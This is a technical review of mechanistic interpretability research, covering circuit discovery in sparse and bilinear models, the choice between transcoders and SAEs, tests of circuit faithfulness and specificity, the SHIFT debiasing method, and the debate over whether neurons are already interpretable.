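They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95 per cent, and the median size of those circuits was 12 neurons. The circuits were less good at accounting for everything the model does. Removing the "eat" circuit still left 20 per cent of the original probability. For a prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons preserved the prediction, but removing them still left more than 90 per cent of the original probability, which suggests that other neurons can produce the same prediction.

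The circuits contain only MLP neurons. Attention runs normally throughout, so the circuits leave part of the computation unexplained. The study also gives no circuit sizes for its dense models, so it doesn't show how much smaller the sparse circuits are.

#### Testing dictionaries against a known answer

Here the MLP's output is a sum of known vectors, one for each active neuron, so a dictionary's features can be compared with the true ones, which are unknown in an ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of features and of active features, and found the learned direction closest to each true output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's, even though the SAE receives as input the vector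 it has to reconstruct.

This is some of the best evidence for preferring transcoders when studying MLPs. One objection is that the transcoder has exactly the same form as this MLP. To address this, Korznikov and colleagues tried other numbers of active features, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, and the transcoder did better every time. These variants are all still wide, sparse networks like the MLP they imitate, so the advantage could be smaller for an ordinary MLP. Also, 0.709 is far from perfect recovery, even though the dictionary's size and sparsity were set to the correct values.

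### Bilinear MLPs

Bilinear MLPs don't have fewer connections, but every connection has a fixed strength. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, leave the nonlinearity out of a gated MLP, so that each neuron is a plain product of two linear functions, such as

$$(a + 2b)(a - b) = a^2 + ab - 2b^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two features. The coefficients 1, 1 and −2 are the same on every prompt, whereas an ordinary MLP has no fixed weights between SAE features. With SAEs on both sides, and leaving out biases, a later feature's activation is

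$$f'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j,k} B_{ijk}\, f_j\, f_k\Big)$$

where all the $B_{ijk}$ come from the weights. The edges now belong to pairs of features, as they do for queries and keys in attention. With 50 active input features, there are 1,275 possible pairs for each output feature, counting each feature's pair with itself.

Pearce and colleagues simplify each output by rewriting it as a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$. In image classifiers, only a few of the $\lambda_i$ were large, and keeping only the corresponding directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ barely reduced accuracy. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word after "not". Many other output features also needed only a few directions. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) had argued earlier for the same approach.

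Bilinear models reached the same loss as ordinary gated ones in the same training time, and a marginally higher loss on the same amount of data. Of the three changes, switching to bilinear models reduces training efficiency the least, but it also does the least to limit the number of connections.

### Do these circuits describe ordinary models?

Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models do poorly on much the same tokens, overlapping about as much as two dense models trained from different seeds. This is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict. The long-list error is stronger evidence, because they predicted it from a sparse circuit and it also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

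They also trained weight-sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for predicting a colon or a new line worked less well. These edits suggest that the two models represent the same information, though the training had pushed them to match. They don't show that the dense model computes this information in the same way.

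Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP, with an eighth as many neurons, to imitate one of their sparse MLPs. Each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing, and the result suggests that a dense model could contain the same features in a compressed form. But unlike an ordinary model, this dense network was trained to imitate a sparse one.

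The main argument against generalising from sparse models to dense ones is that limiting weights or neurons changes which solutions are easy to learn. Unlike a sparse model, a dense model can spread a computation over thousands of small effects. Gao and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, a sparse model's neat circuit would be a result of how it was trained and a poor guide to the dense model's circuit.

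Simplified models are already useful for testing interpretability methods, since the comparison of transcoders and SAEs needed only a model with known features. The circuits found in simplified models are better treated as hypotheses about ordinary models and tested by intervening on those models directly. Gao and colleagues suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviours, such as refusal or deception, by training a bridged sparse model on those behaviours alone. This would take far less compute than explaining a whole model.

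## Testing whether a circuit is right

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis about the model, whether it came from gradients, an attribution graph or a search. It makes sense to run the quick automatic tests first and those that need human judgement last.

### Faithfulness on new prompts

Faithfulness and completeness scores mean little if they are measured on prompts that were used to find the circuit. Marks and colleagues score their agreement circuits on held-out prompts with the same sentence structure. Prompts with a different structure are a harder test.

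IOI prompts, for example, come in two orders. The answer "Mary" can be the first name ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") or the second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives the faithfulness of GPT-2 circuits on both:

| Circuit found on | Tested on answer first | Tested on answer second |
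|---|---|---|
| Answer first | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Answer second | −0.25 | 0.12 |

All four scores are poor. Both circuits also did better on prompts where the answer came second, whichever order was used to find them, so the score depended more on the prompts than on the circuit.

An average score can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, retested the original IOI circuit, which researchers had worked out by hand. On average it recovered most of GPT-2's logit difference, but scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that scores 60 per cent on half the prompts and 140 per cent on the rest averages 100 per cent, even though it doesn't reproduce the model's logit difference on any prompt.

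Researchers can also make a circuit look better by choosing its size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is public and covers four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. A later competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scored each method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. This removes the choice of size, but it rewards circuits whose faithfulness goes above 1. Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods by the average distance of faithfulness from 1, which avoids that problem.

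Completeness is a weak test on its own. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared several discovery methods and found that ablating the circuit left a low score whichever method had produced it, even though the circuits differed in quality. Ablation easily breaks a model, so a good completeness score is little evidence for a circuit without a good faithfulness score.

### How the ablation changes the score

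The original study of the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. It ablated whole nodes outside the circuit, set them to their means, and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices without changing the circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
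| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Dividing the average logit differences can give a very different score from averaging the percentages for each prompt. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. The percentages for the two prompts are 75 and 200, which average 138 per cent.

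Some of these choices have a right answer. A circuit defined by its edges should be tested with edge ablation, and one that specifies token positions should be tested at those positions. For IOI, combining the two gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which is worrying because this test matches the original hypothesis best.

The value to insert when ablating an edge depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose true circuit is known because it was compiled from a program. The program computes the share of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same on every input. Setting that edge to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. An earlier comparison counted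 the edge as part of the correct circuit but tested three discovery methods that used values from other inputs, so it penalized them for leaving the edge out. When the correct circuit was defined with the same ablation the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

#### Resampling features

SAE features raise a further difficulty because most of them are zero most of the time. Working with a 216,000-parameter character-level model trained on Shakespeare, one team couldn't keep the model's output close enough to the original with ordinary resampling. Zero ablation did better. The team suspects that resampling from a random input switches on too many features at once.

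Their alternative, cluster resampling, finds places in the training text where the features being kept have similar values. It takes the values of all the other features from those places, so the combination is one the model might really encounter. In one example this gave a circuit of 20 features, compared with 59 under zero ablation, for about the same change in output. But the method can drop a feature that the model uses because the other features predict it. A smaller circuit found this way describes the model's state more briefly, but doesn't necessarily explain the computation better. The method is also slow, because each step searches stored activations for the whole training set.

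#### Error nodes

A feature circuit should have two scores, one with its error nodes and one without, since the two differed greatly for the agreement circuits. After an intervention, researchers can either recompute the error terms or hold them at their original values. Holding them fixed lets information from the original prompt bypass the ablated features, and the amount can be large. In the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 6 per cent at the first layer to 53 per cent at layer 22.

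#### The metric

Choosing the right name is easier for a circuit than reproducing all the model's output probabilities. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for IOI circuits from several random starting points. The two least similar circuits shared 6 per cent of their edges when the search required only the right name, and 34 per cent when it required a match to the full output distribution. The stricter metric rules out more of the alternative circuits, but it also brings in edges that have nothing to do with choosing between two names.

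### Random controls

Ablating any set of active nodes does some damage, so the damage from ablating the circuit should be compared with the damage from ablating random nodes. The random set should have the same number of nodes and the same mix of types as the circuit, and any features in it should be active on the test prompts. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on those prompts, so ablating a random draw from the whole dictionary would do little damage and make any circuit look important by comparison.

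Random circuits also provide a baseline for faithfulness scores. In *Query Circuits*, they scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam questions, so a circuit that scored 0.25 would have explained very little.

Beating a random set is still not enough to show that a circuit is right. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions. These results do not by themselves show that the neurons hold information about capitals.

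But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The model depends on that constant signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carries information about Paris or Stockholm. Paired prompts would have excluded such neurons. Circuits found by zero ablation must therefore also be tested by resampling activations from other questions.

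Circuits found by an optimised search also need a control in which the same search is run on a task the model can't do. Drori's search on weight-sparse models found a working circuit for a nonsense task, and a comparison with random sets of nodes would not have revealed that problem.

### Interventions with a predicted result

A better test is to predict which new answer an intervention will produce, and then run the experiment. Predicting only that the old answer will become less likely is not enough. The best example so far is swapping Texas features for California features, which changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

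Yavuz tested whether selected neurons carry the intermediate step of a two-step question. To name the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz took the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and inserted them into the two-step question. If the neurons carry the intermediate step, the model should answer "Simba". The answer began with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases across three small models. Using random neurons instead never made the model prefer the intermediate step.

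This is less convincing than the Sacramento result because these models often mistakenly answer with the intermediate step without any intervention, so a general disturbance could produce the same error. Inserting values from an unrelated two-step question that didn't involve Simba also removed most of the preference for the right answer. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate step. A swap that leads to an answer the model would never give by accident avoids both problems.

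#### A negative result on edges

Most of these tests concern nodes, although the edges distinguish a circuit from a list of features. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David replicated the algorithm of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 Small to see whether the edges explain individual predictions. For each of five prompts, David checked whether the tokens promoted by the feature with the largest effect on the output matched the model's answer. They matched in two cases. The top feature promoted closing brackets after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great", which GPT-2 continues with "Again" at 95 per cent probability, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words.

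Even in the two successful cases, the strongest edges into the top feature came from features with no clear meaning or from a feature for casual exclamations. David concluded that ordinary SAEs, each trained on one place in the model, can't be chained into a full explanation, but that cross-layer transcoders probably can.

Five prompts are too few to establish that. David also judged the features by eye and used the plain gradient of the loss, which becomes very small when the model is as confident as it is about "Again". Several weaker features could together explain what the top one doesn't. Still, the complaint is fair, because published circuits usually come with scores for their nodes but little evidence that the edges help anyone understand the answer. One could test whether the edges help by giving people the graph with and without them and asking them to predict the effect of an intervention.

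### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should contain much the same nodes from one prompt to the next, and it should matter more for that task than for others. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani measured both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used six tasks:

- two-digit addition
- Boolean logic
- IOI
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- easy school science questions
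- hard school science questions

The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. Each task had 1,000 prompts for finding circuits and 200 others for measuring accuracy.

Let $C_i$ be the circuit for prompt $i$, made of the top 10 per cent of nodes. The task circuit $S$ contains every node that appears in at least half of these circuits. **Reuse** is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

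$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

**Necessity** compares the accuracy after ablating the task circuit with the accuracy after ablating a random set $R$ of the same size and composition:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R\ \text{ablated}) - \mathrm{acc}(S\ \text{ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

Suppose the model gets 90 per cent right. If ablating the random set lowers accuracy to 85 per cent and ablating the circuit lowers it to 40 per cent, necessity is 0.5.

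The **specificity gap** for task $A$ is the drop in accuracy on $A$ from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop on $A$ from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 30 on average, the gap is 50 points. A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit lowers accuracy only as much as ablating the other circuits does on average.

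Li and Subramani scored the nodes with both integrated gradients (IG) and RelP:

| | Heads and MLP blocks, IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific, while neuron circuits are specific but hardly consistent. Testing only necessity would not have revealed this difference.

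Much of the overlap between task circuits comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads with general-purpose roles, including one attention sink. An MLP block has thousands of neurons and can do something different for each task, so a shared block doesn't imply a shared algorithm. Whole blocks may be too large a unit for distinguishing the tasks.

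Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared for every prompt, then excluded those that addition shared with another task. Ablating the remaining components removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. Boolean logic had low necessity with both kinds of node, though a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

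Ablating with means instead of zeros gave nearly the same accuracy drops for heads and MLP blocks (a correlation of 0.97) and similar drops for neurons (0.86 and 0.80 for the two scoring methods). The two ablations agreed much more closely than Yavuz found for the capital questions, probably because Li and Subramani chose nodes using paired prompts.

#### Feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B

Features might be expected to combine the two strengths, since a good feature stands for one concept wherever it occurs. Li and Subramani tested this in one model, Gemma-2-2B, with a public JumpReLU dictionary of about 16,000 features on the residual stream after each layer. These are averages over the six tasks with integrated gradients, except for the first entry, which gives the range across tasks:

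| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91 to 100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Nodes in the task circuit | Not compared | 2,242 | 226 |
| Specificity gap (share of normal accuracy) | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Reuse was 2 to 5 per cent for Boolean logic and the science questions.

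Feature splitting could explain the low reuse, if different prompts use different narrow features for the same purpose. In that case, a dictionary four times as wide should lower reuse by splitting features further, but reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks tested and fell only slightly on the third, addition. Grouping similar features before counting them, as researchers do by hand for attribution graphs, would also be worth trying.

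The difference in circuit size partly reflects how Li and Subramani selected nodes. For each prompt, they took the top 10 per cent of all 239,616 neurons, which is about 24,000. For features, they took the top 10 per cent of those with a nonzero score, or roughly 1,000 to 3,000. The neuron circuits therefore started out at least seven times as large. Features reached similar necessity and specificity with a tenth as many nodes, but this comparison alone doesn't show that neurons need ten times as many.

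Features can be reused across a task's prompts without being needed for accuracy, as in indirect object identification (IOI). About a fifth of each prompt's feature circuit belonged to the IOI task circuit, a larger share than for most tasks. But removing the task circuit's 256 shared features did not reduce accuracy, apparently because they represent the sentence template and not the names.

That explanation is plausible, but the two ablations differed in size. Ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name extremely unlikely, but it also removed more than four times as many features. A fairer comparison would ablate 256 features particular to the prompt. Whatever the result, a circuit made only of recurring features can leave out the part that does the task. A better description of the IOI circuit might be a set of roles, such as "the name that appears only once", each filled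 by different features on different prompts.

### More than one circuit for the same task

Different circuits for the same task can each pass many of these tests. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits, with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both got every IOI prompt right when all other edges were set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. A set of 20 IOI circuits had just 11 edges in common. The search also found different circuits for each of eight other benchmark tasks.

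They also found an IOI circuit of only three edges, which runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. By itself, it gets 86.7 per cent of prompts right. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, so someone who ablated edges one at a time would have dismissed all three. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 per cent.

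One of two explanations for results like these is that models really contain several routes to the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways wrote the answer at the same time. Chen and colleagues favour this view and argue that their circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation.

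The second explanation is that the search has too many edges to choose from. GPT-2 has more than 30,000 at this level of detail, so an optimiser may be able to assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't use as a unit. Chen and colleagues' proof fits this explanation too, since it relies on the huge number of subsets whose contributions add up to nearly the same output. Running a circuit with everything else set to zero shows that the circuit can do the task, but not that the model does the task that way.

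Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons, which avoided an open-ended search. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, and 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, prompts on which the model is confident are better for finding which nodes matter.

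None of these experiments used SAE features, for which the choice of dictionary is another source of variation. For any kind of node, the practical response is to repeat the search with other seeds and scoring methods, report what recurs, and call the result "a circuit" for the task rather than "the circuit" unless the alternatives have failed.

### SHIFT: a test by use

Someone who understands a circuit should be able to use it to change the model. Marks and colleagues tried this with SHIFT, which removes an unwanted influence from a classifier. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every training example right by learning gender instead of profession. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

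They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M and then followed these steps:

1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's correct answers on the training set. It had 67 features.
2. Look at the text that activates each feature and the tokens it promotes, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession. They judged that 55 features did not. One of these, for example, was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née".
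3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data with the features still removed.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier classifies least accurately.

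| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using the balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

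A rival method, the concept bottleneck, classifies a biography using only how similar its representation is to 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT did better, and with retraining it almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT on neurons, because almost none of the neurons in the circuit were interpretable.

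This result is good evidence that people understood the features. If the supposed gender features had carried information about nursing, removing them would have lowered accuracy on professions. The result is not evidence about the edges, because SHIFT doesn't use them. A ranked list of features would have worked just as well. The case was also easy, because gender is simple to recognise in text. Raters gave the features in this circuit an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 62 for the agreement circuit.

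Later comparisons are more mixed. Karvonen and colleagues built an automatic version of the task into SAEBench so that dictionaries can be compared on it. The second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well methods locate a concept that researchers specified in advance. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better on this track than the raw coordinates of the activation vector. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from examples chosen to isolate the concept. Methods with nonlinear components later made substantial further gains in the BlackboxNLP shared task.

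A supervised method is probably the better choice when good examples of the concept are available. SHIFT is for cases where nobody has such examples, or where nobody knows beforehand what the classifier has picked up. A convincing follow-up would be to hide an influence less obvious than gender and test whether people who don't know about it can find it in the circuit.

### A checklist for published circuits

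- Do the faithfulness and completeness scores belong to the exact graph in the diagram, and do they come from new prompts? How much do they vary between prompts?
- What values did the researchers insert, at which token positions, and what did they do with the error nodes? Does the result survive a second kind of ablation?
- Does the circuit beat a random set of the same size, drawn from nodes that are active on these prompts?
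- Did an intervention produce a specific answer that the researchers had predicted, and that isn't one of the model's usual mistakes?
- How much of the circuit recurs on individual prompts, and do the recurring nodes include the ones that choose the answer?
- Does ablating the circuit harm its own task more than unrelated ones?
- Which nodes and edges reappear with another seed, dictionary or scoring method?
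- Has anyone used the circuit to change the model's behaviour, and did it work better than a method that needs no circuit?

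## Learned features or neurons

Training a large dictionary can take thousands of GPU hours, and error nodes hold whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE into the residual stream usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq extrapolated this from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find.

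The model's own MLP neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, but circuits built from them may be larger or harder to read than circuits built from learned features.

### Measuring neurons in the right place

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on the four agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. For each task, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The features came from Llama Scope's SAEs on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, with 32,000 features per SAE. Arora and colleagues kept the nodes with the highest scores and set the rest to their averages. The circuit could also include an SAE's error term if its score was high enough.

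Arora and colleagues measured the neurons inside the MLP, before the down-projection matrix turns their activations into the MLP's output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the output, which Marks and colleagues had used.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.4). It adds (1.0, −0.6, 0.8) to the MLP output. A circuit of neurons represents this contribution with one node, while a circuit of output coordinates needs three, each of which also includes contributions from other neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP output has 4,096 coordinates.

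Arora and colleagues suspect that the nonlinearity explains the difference. It acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which neuron holds which information. The output's coordinates are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and get a model that computes the same thing.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion. Neurons also did well when the researchers had no paired prompts and measured each node against zero.

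The circuit is much less compact when measured in edges than in nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness, a graph too large for a person to read.

The comparison also omits transcoders, which are probably a stronger alternative to neurons than SAEs are because they approximate the MLP's computation. Arora and colleagues similarly object that Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with neurons selected by activation but never ran their gradient-based tracing on neurons. Neurons match SAEs on subject-verb agreement, but it is less clear how they compare with the best learned features.

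### The Texas neurons

Arora and colleagues then tried the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as one of 50 questions about state capitals. They traced back from the five highest logits and kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the total, except 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project. The neurons fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Some neurons fit their labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

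The researchers tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. It is active on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing only this neuron, out of about 459,000, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that single neurons can have an interpretable role in multi-step reasoning.

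The results for the groups are weaker than those from the swaps in Claude. The researchers could choose the factor that worked, and "the capital of some other state" is a looser prediction than "Sacramento". The 23 neurons are also only 9 per cent of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group and describe them.

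### Goodfire's case that networks are "already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the main evidence for superposition.

Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also compared versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If a lack of space forced unrelated concepts together, neurons in the smaller networks should have mixed more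 unrelated concepts instead.

The best-known example of superposition was also in InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and researchers assumed later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says no later neuron uses that combination.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in a gated MLP can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

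Cammarata warns that the exact figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron went from detecting "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself". Calling these patterns related is reasonable, but people can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact. The 90 per cent figure would be more convincing if it came from raters who also judged random pairings.

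Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They report three main results:

- Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.
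- Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues define roles by which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later ones use its output, so texts that look unrelated can belong to the same role.
- A language model with only a description of a neuron could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. At high activations, replacing the neuron's values with ones predicted from the description undid 73 per cent of the damage from ablating it, relative to the most that could be undone.

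Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, a model wrote text from the neuron's description, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

### How many neurons does a token need?

The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons went up:

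| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are far above the 200 neurons for agreement because the larger sets of neurons preserve all of a model's predictions, while an agreement circuit preserves only one choice. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, while Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries for the same model aim for 10 to 150 active features. This difference is probably the best argument for learned features, although using dictionaries at every layer would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9 per cent. A fair comparison would count features and neurons at the same loss.

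Goodfire's model also has a shared expert, an MLP that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of neurons kept under their rule rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. The router may also make neurons look more selective, because it sorts tokens before the neurons process them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. This check has not yet been done on Goodfire's model.

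The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying nonsense text, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are sensible additions because safety researchers most need explanations that hold on unusual inputs.

### Can neurons be clean if superposition is real?

Polysemantic neurons differ from superposition, as the title *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. The 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. Cammarata's evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily than against superposition in the residual stream.

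There is also a theoretical argument for some superposition. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that if features are rare enough, a well-trained network would be inefficient without it. On this view, it is surprising that single neurons are ever interpretable. But the argument doesn't predict how much superposition a given layer should have, so it can't settle whether neurons are good enough for circuits.

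A concept can also be spread over several neurons. A 2023 study of Pythia models found that many neurons were polysemantic, but that concepts could be recovered cleanly from small combinations of them. An SAE or transcoder might represent such a combination as one node.

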